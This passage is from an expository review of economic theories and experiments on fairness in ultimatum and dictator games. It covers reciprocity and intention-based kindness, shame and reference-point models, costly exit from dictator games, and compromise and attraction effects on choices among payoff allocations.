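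Rabin's own measure also divides by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. This makes an offer of 2 equally unkind whether the proposer passed over 5 or 8, since −1.5/3 and −3/6 both equal −0.5. On both measures, passing over an equal split is no worse than passing over a very generous offer.

These results depend on both people expecting offers to be accepted. If a proposer were sure that the responder would refuse 5 and accept 2, he would be doing the responder a favour by offering 2. The theories allow such strange beliefs, so they can predict several outcomes for the same game.

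### Four small ultimatum games

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders care about the offers a proposer passes over. Each proposer had 10 points and two possible offers, one of which was always 8/2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. In three of the games, the other offer was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0. In the fourth it was also 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice. Each responder played all four games, with a different proposer each time, and stated in advance how they would respond to each possible offer.

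When the proposer could have offered 5/5, 44% of responders refused 8/2. The figure was 27% when the alternative was 2/8, 18% when there was no alternative and 9% when the alternative was 10/0.

Responders with fixed preferences over payoff pairs should have given the same answer to 8/2 in all four games. Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999 that 70% of people have an envy parameter α above 1/3, which should make them refuse 8/2 every time. But at least 35% of responders must have refused it when the proposer passed over 5/5 and accepted it when the proposer passed over 10/0. The responder's ranking of two payoff pairs can therefore depend on a third pair that only the proposer could have chosen. This doesn't violate condition alpha, because the responder's own menu never changed.

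Fehr and Schmidt's defence, that α stays constant as long as a person makes the offer, fails here because a person made the offer in all four games. The 44% refusal rate is close to what experimenters find in ordinary ultimatum games, where the proposer can always split the money equally. In their 2006 survey, Fehr and Schmidt put the chance of refusal at 40% to 60% for offers below a fifth of the money. Estimates of α from ordinary ultimatum games therefore probably include some resentment that the proposer passed over the equal split.

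Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's benchmark correctly predicts that responders refused 8/2 more often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was 10/0 or there was no alternative. But it predicts the most refusals when the alternative was 2/8, whereas the most came when it was 5/5. It also predicts no refusals when the alternative was 10/0 or when there was none.

### Why passing over an equal split seems worse

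To find out how people judge kindness, Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone was dividing 10 Swiss francs, about $7, between the two of them. The students rated each division from −100 for the most unkind to +100 for the most kind. When the other person could choose any whole number, the average rating rose with every extra franc and changed sign between an offer of 4 (−23.2) and an offer of 5 (+29.4). People seem to use an equal split as the dividing line. The rating of an offer of 2 then depended on what else the other person could have offered:

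| Offers available to the other person | Average rating of an offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Any whole number from 0 to 10 | −71.9 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | −70.6 |
| 2 or 8 | −47.7 |
| 2 only | −31.5 |
| 2 or less | −9.1 |

Falk and Fischbacher explain this by arguing that nobody can reasonably expect a person to leave themselves with less than the other. Someone who keeps 8 when the only alternative was to keep 2 has declined to be unfair to themselves, which reveals little about whether they meant to be unfair to the other person. That excuse isn't available if they could have kept 5. When someone offered 8 and kept 2, the students rated the offer about the same whether the only alternative was to offer 2 (+61.9) or the person could offer any amount (+62.0). The rating fell only when the person could not have offered less.

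Their theory defines kindness as the product of two terms:

kindness = intention factor × (responder's payoff − proposer's payoff)

The payoff difference compares the two people with each other, whereas Rabin's and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measures compare the offer with other offers. For 8/2 the difference is −6. The intention factor is at most 1. When an offer leaves the responder behind, its value depends on the alternative:

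- If the alternative gives the responder more and doesn't put the proposer behind, the factor is 1.
- If the alternative gives the responder more but puts the proposer behind, the factor is 1 minus the proposer's shortfall under the alternative, divided by the responder's shortfall under the actual offer. It can't fall below ε.
- If the alternative gives the responder no more, the factor is ε.

The parameter ε runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a person minds an unequal outcome that nobody intended. Someone with ε = 1 cares only about outcomes, as in the Fehr-Schmidt theory, and someone with ε = 0 cares only about intentions. When a proposer has several alternatives, the factor is the highest that any of them gives.

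Passing over 5/5 therefore gives a factor of 1 and a kindness of −6. Passing over 2/8 gives 1 − 6/6 = 0, so the factor is ε. Passing over 4/6 would give a factor of 1 − 2/6 = 2/3 and a kindness of −4 for anyone whose ε is at most 2/3.

The responder's utility is again money plus the product of the proposer's kindness and the responder's effect on the proposer, but that product now has a weight ρ for reciprocity. The theory also requires both people's expectations to be correct. If the proposer expects the responder to refuse often, the expected gap between their payoffs is smaller, and the responder has less to resent. The theory therefore predicts a probability of acceptance rather than a yes or no. For 8/2, the probability is 5/(12ρ) when the alternative is 5/5 and 5/(12ερ) when it is 2/8, up to a maximum of 1. (The article swaps these two formulas, which contradicts its own explanation.)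 A responder with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5 would accept 42% of the time against 5/5 and 83% of the time against 2/8.

| The proposer's other offer | Responders who refused 8/2 | Kindness by the halfway benchmark | Kindness by Falk and Fischbacher's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −3 | −6ε |
| None | 18% | 0 | −6ε |
| 10/0 | 9% | +1 | −6ε |

Falk and Fischbacher's theory explains why the game with a 5/5 alternative differs from the others, and it allows for some refusals in those other games. But it treats them as identical, although refusals fell by a third from the game with a 2/8 alternative to the one with no alternative, and by half from there to the one with a 10/0 alternative. The students' ratings of very similar menus followed the same order, at −47.7, −31.5 and −9.1. The raw ratings therefore match the refusals better than the formula Falk and Fischbacher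 built from them. They describe their intention factor as an approximation, and mention a referee's suggestion that it may also matter whether the alternative would have raised the total.

### What (6,6) does to the other two offers

Suppose a proposer chooses between (10,2) and (8,5), and the other person can refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. The two theories differ on how adding (6,6) changes the kindness of the original offers.

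| Offer | Halfway benchmark, without (6,6) | Halfway benchmark, with (6,6) | Falk and Fischbacher, without (6,6) | Falk and Fischbacher, with (6,6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,2) | −1.5 | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| (8,5) | +1.5 | +1 | −3ε | −3 |

With the halfway benchmark, adding (6,6) makes (10,2) more unkind. Responders refuse (10,2) if Y is above 2/15 when (6,6) is unavailable, and if Y is above 1/10 when it is available. Nobody refuses (8,5) in either case. A proposer who worries about refusals therefore has more reason to give up (10,2), and may well move to (8,5).

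In Falk and Fischbacher's theory, (10,2) was already fully unkind, because the proposer could have chosen (8,5) and still come out ahead of the responder, so adding (6,6) makes no difference to it. But (8,5) is no longer the best the proposer could do for the responder, so responders should resent it more and proposers have less reason to choose it. The effect is probably small, since responders who refuse (8,5) give up 5. Even with (6,6) available, a responder needs a ρ more than eight times as high to refuse (8,5) as to refuse (10,2). Still, the theories differ on which of the original offers becomes less attractive when an equal one is added.

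Neither theory gives a dictator much reason to change. The recipient in a dictator game can't refuse, and hasn't done anything kind or unkind for the dictator to repay. Under the halfway benchmark, a reciprocal dictator keeps everything. In Falk and Fischbacher's theory, a dictator may share, but only out of a dislike of unequal outcomes, which ε measures. Reciprocity mainly explains how recipients respond and how people divide money when they expect a response.

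### Contrast or intention?

Responders may refuse an offer of 2 when the proposer could have chosen 5/5 because 2 looks small next to 5, just as a price looks high next to a lower one. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require responders to consider the proposer's motives.

Several experiments show that the alternatives matter but not why. Jordi Brandts and Carles Solà studied refusals and reference points in simple games in 2001, and Falk and Fischbacher count that experiment among those showing that fair intentions matter. In *How Manipulable Are Fairness Perceptions?*, Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf (2004) asked about price rises and wage cuts, which people tend to think unfair when a firm is exploiting a shift in demand. Adding a worse alternative made the final outcome seem less unfair, and adding a better one made it seem more unfair. A firm might therefore make a wage cut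 more acceptable by mentioning a deeper one it had considered. Similarly, real refusals were half as common when the proposer had the 10/0 option as when the proposer had no choice. But a contrast between the numbers could explain both results.

Voslinsky, Lahav and Azar (2021), in *Does a second offer that becomes irrelevant affect fairness perceptions*, separated the two explanations with an ultimatum game in which the proposer has 100 coins and makes two sealed offers, each between 20 and 60. The responder picks one without looking, then sees both, and can accept or refuse only the one they picked. If responders refuse low offers because of the contrast with the lost offer, an offer of 20 should look worse when the lost offer was 40 than when it was 30. If they refuse because of the proposer's intentions, it should look better, because the proposer was willing to give 40.

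The 203 students in the experiment rated the proposer's fairness from 1 to 7, and each extra 10 coins in the offer they had not picked raised the rating by almost half a point. They were also more willing to accept a given offer when the other one was higher. The same equal offer can therefore count for a proposer who made it and against a proposer who passed it over. However, all the answers were hypothetical. The fairness ratings also depended partly on luck, because students gave the offer they had picked nearly twice as much weight as the other, although the proposer had made both without knowing which would count.

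### When chance makes the offer

Experimenters can measure how much reciprocity remains without intentions by letting chance make the first move. In Sally Blount's 1995 experiment, responders were more lenient towards a random device than towards a person. Falk and Fischbacher's theory can reproduce this result because it gives a random offer an intention factor of ε. With ρ = 2 and ε = 0.2, the theory predicts that responders accept an offer of 2 out of 10 from a person 21% of the time and from a random device every time. For an offer of 1 out of 10, the figures are 7% and 35%.

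Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) point out weaknesses in Blount's design in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, which a journal published in 2008. People who faced human proposers, unlike those who faced the random device, made decisions in both roles before learning which one they had, so they may have been thinking partly as proposers. In one treatment, Blount also told responders that there were proposers when the experimenters had made the offers.

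Falk and colleagues used a different game, in which persons A and B begin with 12 points each, worth one Swiss franc apiece. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then pass points back to A one for one, or spend points to punish A, who loses 3 points for each point spent. B decides on a response to every possible move before learning which move was made. In one treatment A chose the move, and in the other the experimenter chose it by rolling dice in front of B. The chance of each move on the dice matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and B knew those chances in both treatments. So if B responded differently to A than to the dice, it could not be because one was more likely to do harm.

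Some 33 people played as B when A chose, and 23 did when the dice chose.

| | A chose the move | Dice chose the move |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that B imposed after losing 6 points to A | 8.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Average reward that B gave after A gave up 6 points | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |
| People playing as B who neither rewarded nor punished | 0% | 30% |
| People playing as B who rewarded or punished in a consistent way | 76% | 39% |

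When dice chose A's move, the median response was to do nothing, whatever the roll. Across all the moves, each extra point that A gave improved B's treatment of A by about 1.2 points when A chose and by 0.3 points when the dice chose. The response to the dice was thus about a quarter as large, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

The Fehr-Schmidt theory predicts no difference between the treatments. After A takes 6 points, A has 18 and B has 6, and each point that B spends on punishment narrows the gap by 2. If B's α is above 1/2, B should spend all 6 points, leaving both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have an α above that level, so A should lose at least 7.2 points on average. That is close to the 8.1 points that people took from A when A chose the split, but about five times what they took when a dice roll determined it. Values of α inferred from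 games with human proposers therefore greatly overstate how much people will pay to remove a gap that nobody chose to create.

Falk and Fischbacher describe another experiment by the same three economists, which tested whether people punish uncooperative behavior even when doing so cannot reduce inequality. Three people played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. They could then pay to punish one another, at a price high enough that punishing a defector did not narrow the gap between cooperator and defector. People who only want to reduce inequality have no reason to pay for this, but 46.8% of the cooperators punished defectors anyway.

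Evidence that people reward good intentions is more mixed. Falk and colleagues list four earlier studies that found little or no sign of it. They suggest the effect was hard to detect in some of these studies because the first mover could only be more or less generous, and could never do harm.

### Why people refuse when nobody is to blame

In the four small ultimatum games, 18% of responders refused 8/2 when the proposer had no choice, and 9% refused it when the proposer had chosen it over 10/0. Those 9% turned down the kinder of two offers, so they are the most likely to have refused because of the division alone. Either inequity aversion or spite could explain their refusals. In a two-person game, the two are equivalent when the responder is behind, because a positive α means that the responder would pay to make the other person poorer.

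Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, add a moral motive to this. They assume that people partly ask themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do. A strategy x includes both the offer a person would make and the smallest offer the person would accept, because people choose before knowing which role they will have. Person i's utility when playing against j is:

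U_i = (1 − κ) · π(x_i, x_j) − α · (amount i is behind) − β · (amount i is ahead) + κ · π(x_i, x_i)

Here π(x_i, x_j) is what i gets, and π(x_i, x_i) is what i would get if the other person also chose x_i. The weight κ, from 0 to 1, measures moral concern.

If people value money one for one and wouldn't refuse an offer as good as their own, the smallest share of the total that they accept is

α / (1 − κ + 2α)

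With κ = 0 this is the Fehr-Schmidt threshold. With α = 0 it is zero, so a person with no spite accepts any positive offer, however moral they are. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that a person refuses some positive offers if and only if they have some spite. For a person with some spite, moral concern raises the threshold because it lowers the weight on the money they would lose by refusing. Someone with α = 0.25 and no moral concern has a threshold of about 1.7 out of 10, so they accept an offer of 2. With κ = 0.5 the threshold rises to 2.5, and they refuse it.

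This may explain why both selfish and generous people refuse low offers. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe applied their model to estimates of people's preferences from an earlier experiment and found two types who would refuse some positive offers. As dictators, one type would give nothing and the other a substantial share. The two types had similar levels of moral concern but different attitudes to other people's payoffs.

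Moral concern can also make responses depend on the available offers, even without resentment. A person with α = 0.5 and κ = 0.25 who would offer 5/5 if they could will refuse 8/2 when 5/5 is available, because accepting it is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.5 to them. Their moral concern doesn't count against refusing, since a copy of them would have offered 5/5. When 8/2 is the only possible offer, a person who refuses it would get nothing against their own copy, instead of an average of 5 across the two roles. That loss counts as 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. They are the responder only half the time, so refusing gains them 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and they accept. They also accept when the alternative is 2/8, if they would keep 8 for themselves as proposer. On this account, some of the extra refusals of 8/2 when 5/5 is available come from people who hold others to the offer they would have made.

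Inequity aversion is unlikely to account for all refusals of unequal offers. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe predict refusal thresholds well below those in earlier experiments. They attribute the gap to differences between the experiments, but we would also expect it if many people refuse in order to punish the proposer for passing over a fairer offer, a motive their model leaves out.

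## The view that the available options set a standard of fairness

A responder who resents an offer of 2 because the proposer could have offered 5 is comparing what the proposer did with what they could have done. People can judge their own choices the same way. On this view, someone choosing among (10,2), (8,5) and (6,6) judges each allocation by how far it falls short of the fairest one available, and dislikes falling short. Taking (10,2) therefore feels worse when (6,6) is available, even to someone who would never choose (6,6). Unlike reciprocity, this motive can affect a dictator, who has nobody's kindness to repay.

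### Sen's case for letting the menu matter

The dinner guest who leaves the last apple but takes one of two is following a rule of good manners. Another of Sen's examples is a person who has learned never to take the largest slice of cake. This person takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if the host adds a large one, which violates condition alpha. Anyone who knows the rule can still predict every choice. *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (Baigent and Gaertner, 1996) identifies exactly which patterns of choice fit such a rule, so an experimenter can test it much as they would test a fixed ranking.

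In the worked menu, a person who never takes the largest payoff chooses (8,5) over (10,2). Adding (6,6) does not change this choice, because (10,2) still has the largest payoff and (8,5) the next largest. Adding (12,0) would change it, because (10,2) would no longer have the largest payoff. The claim about (6,6) therefore depends on a different rule, in which the fairest option sets the standard.

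A menu can also matter because of what people learn from it. In an example of Sen's that Bossert and Suzumura discuss, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the person thinks of the acquaintance, and so how they expect tea there to go. Similarly, a dictator may take the presence of (6,6) as a hint that the experimenter hopes to see equal sharing, and so might switch from (10,2) to (8,5) without feeling any worse about (10,2) itself.

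In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that people care about how they come to have something as well as what they end up with. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush to take it. An economist can capture this by including the available alternatives in the description of each outcome, so that "(10,2) when (6,6) was available" and "(10,2) when it wasn't" count as different outcomes. A fixed ranking of these outcomes can explain any choice. However, since no outcome appears on two menus, no choices can violate alpha, and the theory cannot be tested.

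Bossert and Suzumura's approach, in which a norm forbids certain options on certain menus, rules out more patterns of choice. Suppose the norm forbids (10,2) whenever (6,6) is available. Someone who ranks (10,2) first, (8,5) second and (6,6) last then chooses (10,2) when the only other option is (8,5), but chooses (8,5) when (6,6) is also available. The approach still restricts this person's other choices. If they choose (10,2) over (8,5) in one decision and (10,2) over (7,4) in another, they must also be willing to choose (10,2) when all three of these are available, because the norm forbids nothing when (6,6) is absent.

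### Shame

A norm that forbids an option leaves no room for people who feel bad about taking it and take it anyway. David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski proposed a model in 2012 that does. As Hashidate and Yoshihara describe it, the decision maker is ashamed to be selfish when a fairer allocation was available. In outline:

utility of choosing x from menu M = private value of x − shame(x, fairest allocation on M)

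Someone who chooses the fairest allocation feels no shame. A person with this utility function would pay to avoid some larger menus, unlike someone with a fixed ranking of payoffs, who can ignore any option they don't want.

The model also needs a rule for which allocation is fairest. Dillenberger and Sadowski use the Nash solution from bargaining theory, which picks the allocation with the highest product of the two people's gains. If the gains are simply the payoffs, the products are 20 for (10,2), 40 for (8,5) and 36 for (6,6). The fairest allocation is then (8,5), and adding (6,6) doesn't change the standard. The equal split would set a new standard only if the worse-off person's gain from 5 to 6 counted for a good deal more than the chooser's loss from 8 to 6. So to predict any effect of an equal split, we have to assume that people see it as the fairest option.

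### How the shape of the cost decides what happens

Suppose they do, and that people judge fairness by the gap between the two payoffs. The simplest model of this kind is:

U = own payoff − c(d)

where d is the gap in the chosen allocation minus the smallest gap on the menu. The gaps are 8 in (10,2), 3 in (8,5) and 0 in (6,6). When only (10,2) and (8,5) are available, d is 5 for (10,2) and 0 for (8,5). With (6,6) available, d is 8 for (10,2), 3 for (8,5) and 0 for (6,6). The table shows the utilities for three different costs.

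| Cost c(d) | Pair: (10,2) | Pair: (8,5) | All three: (10,2) | All three: (8,5) | All three: (6,6) | Choice from the pair, then from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3d | 8.5 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6 | (10,2), then (10,2) |
| 0.05d² | 8.75 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.55 | 6 | (10,2), then (8,5) |
| √d | 7.76 | 8 | 7.17 | 6.27 | 6 | (8,5), then (10,2) |

Adding (6,6) raises d by 3 for both of the old allocations. A linear penalty, k times d, therefore lowers both utilities by 3k and doesn't change their order, whatever k is. The person chooses as a Fehr-Schmidt chooser with β = k would, but feels worse when (6,6) is available. With k = 0.3, their best available utility falls from 8.5 to 7.6, so they would give up as much as 0.9 to keep (6,6) off the menu, even though it never changes their choice.

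With the squared cost, the extra 3 matters more to someone who is already far from the standard. It costs 0.45 for (8,5), whose d rises from 0 to 3, and 1.95 for (10,2), whose d rises from 5 to 8, which removes the advantage that (10,2) had in the pair. The square root has the opposite effect, because the first departure from the standard adds the most shame. The extra 3 costs 1.73 for (8,5) but only 0.59 for (10,2). In the pair, a person might give up 2 to choose (8,5) because it was free of shame. Once (6,6) makes both of the old allocations shameful, that person may choose (10,2) instead.

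People differ in how much they mind unfairness, which we can represent by a weight w on the squared or square-root cost. If the cost is w·d², people with w below about 0.036 always take (10,2). Those with w between 0.036 and 0.08 switch from (10,2) to (8,5) when (6,6) is added, those between 0.08 and 0.22 take (8,5) both times, and those above 0.22 switch from (8,5) to (6,6). Suppose these four groups contain 25, 35, 30 and 10 people out of 100. Without (6,6), 60 people choose (10,2) and 40 choose (8,5). With it, 25 choose (10,2), 65 choose (8,5) and 10 choose (6,6). The share of (8,5) rises from 40% to 65%, which violates Regularity. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts the reverse, that adding (6,6) lowers only the share of (8,5).

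If the cost is w·√d, where d is the shortfall from the standard, adding (6,6) makes people with w between about 0.89 and 1.41 switch from (8,5) to (10,2), and those with a higher w switch to (6,6). Nobody chooses (8,5) when all three options are available. A standard alone is therefore not enough to produce a reversal. Whether a reversal occurs, and in which direction, depends on whether the cost grows faster or slower than the shortfall.

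Ordinary dictator games give some evidence about the shape of the cost. When a dictator can split the money equally, the smallest gap on the menu is zero, so d is the gap between the payoffs. A squared cost can then explain why many dictators give something between nothing and half, as squared guilt can in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, but a linear or square-root cost can't. This favours the squared cost and a move towards (8,5). But Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022) note in *Fairness-based Altruism* that dictators who take money from the other person tend to take as much as possible. This fits a cost that flattens out once a person has clearly fallen short of the standard. The cost may well grow quickly over some range and slowly beyond it.

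### Reference points at the ends of the menu

Cox and colleagues define a moral standard without deciding which allocation is fairest. In their theory, people compare an allocation with a moral reference point, which depends on what each person started with and on each person's minimal payoff. A person's minimal payoff is what they get when the other person gets as much as the menu allows. In their example, a dictator splits $10 by keeping $6 and giving $4. If the dictator could have kept everything, the other person gets $4 more than their minimum. If the rules guarantee the other person at least $4, the same choice is the most selfish one possible.

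The reference point is a weighted average:

r = λP + (1 − λ)e

Here P is the pair of minimal payoffs, e is the pair of starting amounts, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. In the worked menu without (6,6), the chooser gets 8 when the other person does best, and the other person gets 2 when the chooser does best, so P is (8,2). With (6,6) available, the other person's highest payoff is 6, which leaves the chooser with 6, so P becomes (6,2). Adding (6,6) therefore lowers the chooser's reference point and leaves the other person's unchanged.

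Cox and colleagues assume that if the reference point moves in one person's favour, the choice does not move against that person. Adding (6,6) moves the reference point against the chooser, so the chooser may switch from (10,2) to (8,5) but never from (8,5) to (10,2). This rules out the reversal that the square-root cost produced.

In this theory, adding (6,6) affects the choice between the other allocations only if it changes P, and not because (6,6) is equal. Suppose (4,8) is already on the menu with (10,2) and (8,5). Then P is (4,2) with or without (6,6), so adding (6,6) can't reverse anyone's choice between the old allocations. In the model with a squared cost, adding (6,6) lowers the smallest gap from 3 to 0, and the person in the table switches from (10,2) to (8,5) as before. An experimenter could use this menu to test whether people respond to the fairest option or to the most generous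 one.

Cox and colleagues tested their theory with 306 dictators at Georgia State University. Each made two decisions about dividing $30 with the same recipient, and the experimenters paid out one of them at random. In one pair of menus, the dictator started with $19 and the recipient with $11. The smaller menu ran in whole dollars from (19,11) to (27,3). The larger menu also extended in the other direction to (11,19), so it included (15,15). Dictators kept an average of $22.80 from the smaller menu and $20.90 from the larger.

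Some of that drop comes from people who simply took one of the new allocations. To deal with this, Cox and colleagues compared each person's two decisions and left out 18 people who may have been as generous as the smaller menu let them be. On the menus that started from (19,11) or (27,3), people kept $23.43 when the reference point favoured them and $22.47 when it favoured the recipient. The difference was 64 cents on menus centred on an equal split and 23 cents, which could easily be chance, on menus centred on (11,19), where the recipient was ahead.

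These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about the effect of equal options. The comparisons combine decisions in which the menu changed with others in which only the starting amounts changed. The larger menu also added eight allocations, so it is unclear whether (15,15) mattered more than the rest.

### Paying to avoid the choice

If the fairest option makes selfish choices unpleasant, some people should prefer not to have that option. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators leave a $10 dictator game and take $9 instead. If they left, the receiver got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third of the participants left. In a version where the receiver wouldn't learn about the game even if the dictator played it, hardly anyone left.

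Ordinary preferences over payoffs don't explain why someone would leave. A selfish person should stay and keep $10, and a person who wants to help should stay and give at least $1. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, leaving is worth 9 − 9β and staying to keep everything is worth 10 − 10β, which is higher for any β below 1.

Shame can explain why people leave if those who leave quietly no longer feel bound by the standard. With the linear cost, keeping all $10 when an equal split is available is worth 10 − 10k, splitting equally is worth 5, and leaving is worth 9. Anyone with k above 0.1 would therefore leave. If k had the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for β, 70% would leave, about twice as many as actually did. So shame of this kind can't be the only reason people share. Some presumably want the other person to have the money, and some may also be ashamed to leave.

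Breitmoser and Vorjohann offer another explanation, which assumes that dictators care about the recipient's well-being and that recipients judge what they get against a reference point they form only when they hear about the game. A recipient who expects $5 and gets $2 is disappointed, but one who never hears of the game is not. A dictator who expects the recipient to have high hopes may therefore do better by leaving before the recipient hears of the game, even if the dictator would have given a lot. In experiments that offer a way out, around half of dictators take it, and Breitmoser and Vorjohann note that Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) found generous givers among them.

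Both explanations depend on the recipient finding out about the game, so costly exit is consistent with both. An experimenter might separate them by telling recipients about the game but not whether the dictator or a random device chose the split. A dictator who worries about the recipient's disappointment would still have a reason to give, while one who worries about looking selfish would have much less reason.

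Some people give even when nobody could think badly of them. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared an anonymous dictator game with a version in which recipients got no information about where the money came from and didn't know they were in an experiment. They concluded that the dictators who gave in that version did so for their own reasons, not because of outside pressure. These dictators may hold themselves to a private standard, but such a standard would still apply after a dictator left the game, so it can't explain why others pay to leave.

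### Can a flexible standard explain anything?

Suppose someone chooses (10,2) over (8,5), but chooses (8,5) when (6,6) is also available. A norm against taking (10,2) when (6,6) is available explains this. If the person had made the opposite choices, a norm against taking (10,2) when (6,6) is unavailable would have explained them just as well. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on which norms a theorist may assume, so a theorist who picks the norm after seeing the choices learns very little. They say that they are offering a method for including norms rather than endorsing every possible norm.

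One answer is to fix the standard by a formula before collecting any data, as Cox and colleagues do. Hashidate and Yoshihara infer people's norms from their choices, but their model of random choice lets the menu matter only through its most pro-social option, which limits what the model can fit. Another answer is to measure the standard separately. In 2013 Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked people to rate how socially appropriate each possible action in a dictator game was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one in the session. The raters had a reason to report what they thought others would consider appropriate, and nothing to gain from making selfish choices look better. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict choices.

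Krupka and Weber compared a standard dictator game with a "bully" version, where both people start with money and the dictator can give or take. The possible final allocations were the same in both games, but the appropriateness ratings and the choices differed. Krupka and Weber also applied their method to earlier experiments by other researchers. The weights that people put on money and on appropriateness were fairly constant across experiments, which would be surprising if the standard were just a label for whatever people chose.

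The same method would work for the menu in the worked example. Suppose a person's utility is their payoff plus γ times an appropriateness rating between −1 and 1, where γ is how much they care about appropriateness. The ratings here are made up.

| | (10,2) | (8,5) | (6,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating when (6,6) is unavailable | −0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Rating when (6,6) is available | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |

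Adding (6,6) lowers the ratings of both old allocations, but it lowers the rating of (10,2) more, so the difference between them grows from 1 to 1.3. Since (10,2) pays the person choosing 2 more, people with γ between about 1.54 and 2 would switch from (10,2) to (8,5). Nobody would switch between the two if their ratings fell by the same amount, and any switches would go towards (10,2) if the rating of (8,5) fell more. An experimenter could therefore collect ratings from one group and predict the direction of any reversal in another. However, these ratings measure shared norms, and some people may judge themselves by their own standards.

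A theory that can fit almost any result tends to predict new results badly, because it fits the accidents of one data set. Breitmoser and Vorjohann tested their model for this problem with data from nine laboratory experiments, which included 83 conditions and about 6,500 decisions by 981 people. They estimated the model on some conditions and used it to predict others. It consistently predicted better than a standard model of altruism without reference points. Adding envy and guilt to the standard model did not improve its predictions. This is good evidence that reference points help explain giving, although the reference points in their model depend on people's incomes and on what happens by default, not on the fairest option available.

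Standards of fairness can also change with experience. In *What Makes a Price Fair*, Herz and Taubinsky had people divide 100 chips for 15 rounds. In some markets two proposers competed for one responder and offered nearly everything, while in others two responders competed for one proposer and got very little. Everyone then played 15 rounds of an ultimatum game with one proposer and one responder. At first, the lowest offer that responders would accept was on average 36% higher among those who had seen generous offers than among those who had seen low ones. About half of the difference remained at the end. In further experiments, they estimated that 50% to 75% of the effect came from the offers people had observed, and the rest from what they had earned.

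Two explanations fit the results equally well. People's idea of a fair offer may have moved by about 50%, or they may have kept the same idea and cared about it 50% more or 50% less. The same ambiguity affects the worked menu. Suppose seeing (6,6) makes someone with a linear cost care more about fairness, so that k rises from 0.35 to 0.45. They take (10,2) from the pair, where it is worth 8.25 against 8 for (8,5), but take (8,5) from all three, where it is worth 6.65 against 6.4 for (10,2). A linear cost with a fixed k can't produce this reversal. Ratings could help identify the cause. If (6,6) changes people's choices between (10,2) and (8,5) but not how far apart they rate them, the weight on fairness has probably changed and the standard has not.

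## The view that an added option works by making another one the middle choice

Adding (6,6) to the example menu introduces a fairer option, but it also makes (8,5) the middle one. The chooser's 8 now lies between 10 and 6, and the other person's 5 lies between 2 and 6. Shoppers often favour the middle product. If people dividing money do the same, more of them could choose (8,5) over (10,2) without changing their idea of what is fair.

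Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, illustrate the effect with cars. Car A is safer than car B but burns more fuel. Someone who prefers A when these are the only two cars may choose B when there is also a car C, which is less safe than B and more economical. This shift toward B, which now ranks second on both safety and fuel economy, is the compromise effect. The attraction effect occurs when the added car is instead D, which is less safe and less economical than B but more economical than A. Hardly anyone wants D, but B's share rises when it is added, as B is better than D in both respects and A is better only on safety.

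Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, and Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in 1989. Researchers have since found one or the other in choices among job candidates, gambles and restaurant dishes, sometimes with real money at stake. However, in the meta-analysis of context effects described earlier, adding an option raised the absolute shares of existing options only slightly.

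### Payoffs as two attributes

To carry these effects over to the worked menu, let "what I get" and "what you get" stand in for safety and fuel economy. This makes sense only for a chooser who cares about both. A selfish person has one attribute to consider and takes whatever pays them most. For everyone else, three additions create different arrangements:

- (6,6) makes (8,5) the middle option on both payoffs.
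- (7,4) is a decoy for (8,5). It is worse than (8,5) for both people, but it gives the other person 2 more than (10,2) does, so (10,2) doesn't beat it outright.
- (12,0) makes (10,2) the middle option on both payoffs.

If the consumer effects carry over, (6,6) and (7,4) should help (8,5), and (12,0) should help (10,2).

Adding (6,6) can't distinguish this view from the view that the menu sets a standard of fairness, because a standard can also move people to (8,5) if their dislike of falling short of it grows fast enough with the size of the shortfall. Adding (7,4) or (12,0) can distinguish them, because neither lowers the smallest gap on the original menu, which is the gap of 3 in (8,5). Someone who compares each allocation with the fairest one available should therefore rank (10,2) and (8,5) as before.

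Adding (12,0) is also a strict test of a fixed dislike of inequality. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, (12,0) is worth 12 − 12β, so anyone with β below 0.5 prefers it to (10,2), and anyone with β above 0.4 already prefers (8,5). The formula therefore predicts that nobody will choose (10,2) once (12,0) is available, whereas the compromise effect predicts that more people will.

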